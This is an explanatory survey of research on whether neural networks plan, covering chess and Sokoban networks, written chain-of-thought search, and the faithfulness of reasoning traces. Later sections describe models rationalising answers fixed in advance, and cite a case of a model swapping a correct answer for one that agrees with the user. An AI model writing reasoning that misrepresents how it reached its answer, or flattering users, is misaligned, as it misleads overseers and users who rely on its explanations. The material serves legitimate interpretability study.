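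Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. The network's final output had not learned that answer, and the researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training. The activations still contained the correct line, which is hard to explain if the network only retrieves stored answers to whole positions. It could, however, be combining smaller patterns it had learned.

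Researchers can also interfere with one option and check whether the network switches to another. Both networks respond as a search would. For the Sokoban network, there is also evidence of how it builds routes, rejects blocked ones and chooses one, so there is a good case for calling the process search. There is good evidence that Leela's network looks a few moves ahead, but nobody has described the procedure it uses to do so.

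### What carries over to language models

Leela's network has the same general architecture as a language model and is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It does a fixed amount of computation per position, yet it can take its own next turn into account within one forward pass. This is direct evidence that a network can look ahead even if it spends the same time on every output.

Several features of these networks' tasks and training make planning easier to learn. Each network plays a single game, where its activations can represent the board square by square and the same few rules apply everywhere. Training also directly favoured good decisions, through rewards in Sokoban and search results in chess. Pretraining on text favours whatever the writer wrote next, whether or not it was a good choice. Reinforcement learning on a language model's whole responses is closer to the Sokoban training,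 but the tasks are far more varied.

The Sokoban network can also feed an unfinished plan back into its first layer and continue with the same weights. An ordinary language model can do this only by writing tokens, though a looped transformer would come closer to the Sokoban network. Recurrence may not be essential for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. Leela has a different advantage because its attention lets every square exchange information with every other, whereas a token in a language model receives no information from later tokens.

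Given the forgotten puzzles, researchers who found look-ahead in a language model would still have to check that it determines what the model writes. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which a correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but later layers replace it, for example with one that agrees with the user.

Models trained only on lists of moves are an intermediate case, since they learn a game by next-token prediction. Jenner and colleagues cite studies in which such models learned to track the current board in Othello and chess, although the board never appears in their input. Those studies tested for the current position, not future moves, so they don't show whether the models look ahead. The closest result they cite is for a small transformer that learned to find paths through trees, using an algorithm that researchers could identify. Repeating Jenner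 and colleagues' chess experiments on a model trained only on moves would test whether next-token prediction can produce the same kind of look-ahead in a full game.

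## Planning written out as a chain of thought

The game-playing networks output only moves, so any search they do must take place in their activations. A language model can also search in its chain of thought, using the text as memory. It writes down a possible step, reads it back, works out where it leads, and returns to an earlier point if it reaches a dead end.

Suppose a model is playing Countdown and has to make 19 from 4, 5 and 6, using each number once. Its chain of thought might read as follows:

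| What the model writes | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| Try 4 × 5 = 20. That leaves 20 and 6. | Candidate |
| 20 + 6 = 26, 20 − 6 = 14 and 20 × 6 = 120. None of these is 19. | Evaluation |
| Go back to 4, 5 and 6. | Backtrack |
| Try 4 × 6 = 24. That leaves 24 and 5. | New candidate |
| 24 − 5 = 19, so this works. | Evaluation |

The model can't erase what it has written, so it backtracks by writing the earlier state again and continuing from there. The failed attempt stays in the text, which can keep the model from repeating it, although Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the text.

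### How models learned to search in writing

Published text, such as a textbook solution, rarely includes the failed attempts that came before it. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, argue that models trained on such text never learn to recover from a mistake. They wrote 12 search programs for Countdown and recorded every state the programs visited, including dead ends, as text. They then trained one network from scratch on 500,000 of these records and another on only the correct solutions. Although 43% of the recorded searches had failed, the network trained on them solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the network trained on correct solutions.

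*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a record in this format of a program making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The program first calculates 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It writes that neither is a solution, returns to the starting numbers and fails again with 2 × 3. Finally, it adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then adds the remaining 5 to get 10.

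The network had to work out the result of each step itself, whereas a search program has exact rules that determine it. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the network further on its own attempts, favouring those that reached the target. The resulting networks solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

Searchformer, from the same year, learned from records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Its developers claimed that it became "more optimal" than A* because it wrote shorter records. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) question this claim in *Position*. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that networks trained on Countdown can also learn from shortened records without losing accuracy, and concludes that they do part of the search internally. The networks may instead have learned which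 branches to skip, as an amortised policy would.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. This training can make backtracking more common even if nobody rewards it directly, because a model that abandons a bad approach is more likely to reach the right answer. R1's reasoning grew longer during training, and DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model seemed to have a sudden realisation.

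Kambhampati and colleagues instead attribute the extra length to R1's training, which spread the reward for a correct answer evenly over the tokens of the response. By their analysis, this encourages longer text whether or not it helps. A long chain of thought is therefore poor evidence of search unless it also contains alternatives and dead ends.

### Where the planner is

A program can also run the search and call a language model as needed, as in Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) calls this program the search agent. It might prompt the model for five possible next steps, then prompt it to rate how promising each one is. The agent keeps the list of unexplored branches and selects which to extend, while the model has access only to the branch it receives. In the Countdown example, the agent would backtrack by sending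 the model the starting numbers again, so the model would never need to write "go back".

In Tree of Thoughts, the model and the search code plan together. The model proposes candidate steps and estimates how promising they are, and engineers can change the search strategy without changing the model, as they can in provers that search over tactics. When a model writes out the entire search, it also has to keep track of the branches and choose between them. This lets it change strategy partway through, but it won't necessarily act on what it finds. Unlike a search agent programmed to follow the highest-rated branch, a model can write that a move loses and then play it.

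Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both external and internal planning in *Mastering board games by external and internal planning with language models* (2025). In external planning, a tree-search program calls the model. In what the paper calls internal planning, the model writes out the search itself, having trained on records from standard search algorithms.

### Search trees from a board game

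In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the searches they write. The models played four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4×9 board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Models are less likely to have memorised good play in this game than in chess, which is much more common online. The researchers ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

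GPT-5 converted each of 9,696 chains of thought into a search tree. The first level of a tree contains the moves the model considered playing, the second contains the replies it expected, and so on. GPT-5 could include a move only if the text named it. A person also converted 140 of the chains by hand. The two versions matched exactly for 75% of these chains and typically differed by a single move for the rest.

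Models that wrote bigger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, which enlarged its trees without changing its parameters. The advantage came from considering more first moves. After the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, models that looked further ahead did not win measurably more.

The models' longest lines averaged 1.8 moves, counting each player's turn as one. Earlier research on people playing the same game estimated that they look four to six moves ahead and that better players look further. The comparison is rough because those researchers inferred people's searches from their moves. The models may also have looked ahead in their activations without writing it down.

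To find out which parts of a tree affect the choice, Chen and colleagues scored positions with a formula that counts each side's partial lines, such as three pieces in a row. They then compared different rules for choosing a move. The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The full-tree rule starts from the ends of the written lines and works back, assuming that each player picks the best option for themselves. Another rule mixes the two, using a number γ between 0 and 1:

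value of a position = (1 − γ) × its own score + γ × the value after the best next move

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces this to −2. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A player using the myopic rule chooses A, and one using the full-tree rule chooses B. Under the mixed rule, A is worth 5 − 7γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so a player using it chooses A only if γ is below one third.

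The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for every model with enough data. When only one rule predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to 0 for every model. Earlier research had found that a rule using tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic one.

A myopic player still takes some account of the future, because three pieces in an open row threaten a win on the next turn. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats also won more.

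The conclusion that models ignore deeper moves entirely is a little too strong. When the researchers used a more general way to score positions, γ was 0 for ten of the 13 models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage if models write out replies mainly for the moves they like. A position usually looks worse for a player after the opponent's reply, so the rule would then give lower scores to the moves the model had examined most carefully.

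### Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that a model couldn't copy its earlier answer.

| What else the researchers removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–2% |
| The longest branch about a move the model didn't choose | 0–1% |
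| The whole branch about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| That branch, except paragraphs that name only the model's own first moves | 2.5–4.5% |

The written reasoning affects which move the models choose, since removing the branch about the chosen move often changed their choice. But they needed very little of that branch to choose the original move again. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made hardly any further difference.

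This test may leave results of deeper search in the text. The researchers' rule would keep a paragraph such as "so the centre square looks strong" because it names only a first move, but the model might have reached that verdict by looking several moves ahead.

How a model uses finished reasoning can differ from how it produced it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found this difference in two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. When the researchers stopped them after the first step, the models could give the correct answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right. They worked out the answer gradually as they wrote. But when they read a completed chain, they relied mostly on the answer stated in it and did not retrace the steps.

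Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out deep searches but not use them. It may be unable to carry the value of a distant position back through a long text. It may also have learned to give little weight to its own predictions about distant positions, which would be sensible if those predictions are often wrong.

### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how individual sentences affect a model's final answer. They stopped the model just before a sentence, had it continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was present. They counted only continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, because a paraphrase would not show the effect of removing the original.

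Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had more influence on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. A model that starts this way can reach 19 only if it reconsiders, and any calculations after that follow from the change of direction.

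A simpler test, in which researchers interrupt the model and make it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking. Calculations then seem to matter most, since the model can't yet answer without them. But a plan may have made those calculations almost inevitable. Bogdan and colleagues used only 20 chains of thought from one 14-billion-parameter model in their main analysis, on problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

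These results are compatible with the findings on four-in-a-row. Choosing a method in mathematics, like choosing which moves to consider in a game, determines what the model examines at all. Chen and colleagues found that for models that considered only a few moves, knowing those moves made it much easier to predict the final choice.

### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling these texts "reasoning" or "thinking" because those words suggest that users can read the texts as an account of how the model reached its answer. In their main experiments, they trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of an A* search and the path the search found. A* follows exact rules, so a program could check whether the search records the transformers wrote were valid.

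The validity of a record was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then gave each training maze a record from a different maze. Networks trained on these swapped records found paths as well as networks trained on correct records, or better, and accuracy fell only when the training data mixed the two. Reinforcement learning improved the networks' paths but did not necessarily make their records more valid. On an open field with no walls, where A* needs almost no search, a network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records and failed.

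Their group found something similar with pretrained Llama and Qwen models that answered questions. Training on incorrect reasoning with correct answers worked better than training on correct reasoning. They speculate that intermediate text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what the text means to a person. In another study, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its answer, even when it was wrong.

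The maze experiments show that intermediate text can help even when it makes no sense, but they do not show that the meaning of a large pretrained model's reasoning has no effect on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, edited the reasoning of five small models to add a mistake that implied the opposite answer. In a task about spotting anachronisms, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

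Kambhampati and colleagues also dismiss the "aha moment", arguing that a language model has no internal state that could suddenly change and that its next forward pass differs only in having one more token of input. But the activations can change a great deal as text accumulates. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track which answer DeepSeek-R1 favoured as it worked through multiple-choice questions. In one example, R1 at first favoured an answer that was right for an older version of Python. When its reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3, the answer changed in both the text and the probe's readings at about the same point.

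Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared 20 times per 1,000 steps in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout, and 45 times per 1,000 steps in other responses. This is some evidence that the model was not only imitating the style of someone thinking. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model expressed doubt and when its internal confidence shifted.

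Kambhampati and his colleagues object to users treating the intermediate text as a reliable explanation. They accept that the text improves answers, and they exempt from their criticism research on how it helps the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

A model rationalises when it settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning that appears to lead to it. The model makes the decision in its activations, though the written reasoning may look like a search. By 2025 several studies, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, had found that written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer. Researchers have since looked for the decision in the activations.

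Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to use a tool, such as a function that controls a device. Probes could predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote any reasoning, with AUROC scores above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the strongest setting, steering the activations towards the other decision changed what the models did in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

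The reasoning often changed to suit the new decision. In one example, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model only had a function for setting the volume. It normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

Cox and colleagues got similar results on yes-or-no questions. Steering once made a model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the researchers were steering it towards. In other cases, a model stated correct facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

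The steering results show that models can write reasoning to fit a decision, but not that the activations before the first word normally settle that decision, because both groups kept steering while the models wrote. An early signal could also be a tentative decision that the model then checks. In the tool experiments, the probes became less accurate shortly after the reasoning began and recovered by the end. The decision they read at the start matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time, so in some cases it changed.

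Rationalisation seems most common on questions a model could answer without reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues could often use probes to read DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations almost immediately, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as R1 wrote. Cox and colleagues found the answer hardest to predict on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 65% on that task without reasoning and 90% with it.

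A model that has to find a long plan is therefore unlikely to have all of it ready before it starts writing. But it could still make some choices in advance, such as whether to use a tool or which approach to try first. In four-in-a-row, the models often made the same move even after the researchers removed the whole branch of reasoning about it, so the remaining text, or the board itself, was sometimes enough to produce that move.

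### Which criteria written search meets

Written search gives much clearer evidence that a language model generates and evaluates alternatives than anything researchers have found in hidden activations. The Countdown trace contains two candidates and the reason the first fails. Information about the future is also easier to find in a written plan, since anyone can read it without training a probe.

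A model may write a plan and not follow it, so researchers still have to intervene to establish forward planning, backward planning or choice. For evaluation and choice, evidence from four-in-a-row supports a causal role for a model's first assessment of a move, but not for the longer lines it writes.

Editing the chain of thought would be a stricter test than deleting it. Researchers could take a written sequence of moves in which the first move wins three turns later, change one reply so that the first move loses, and remove every later evaluation of that move. A model that uses its deeper search should then choose a different move.
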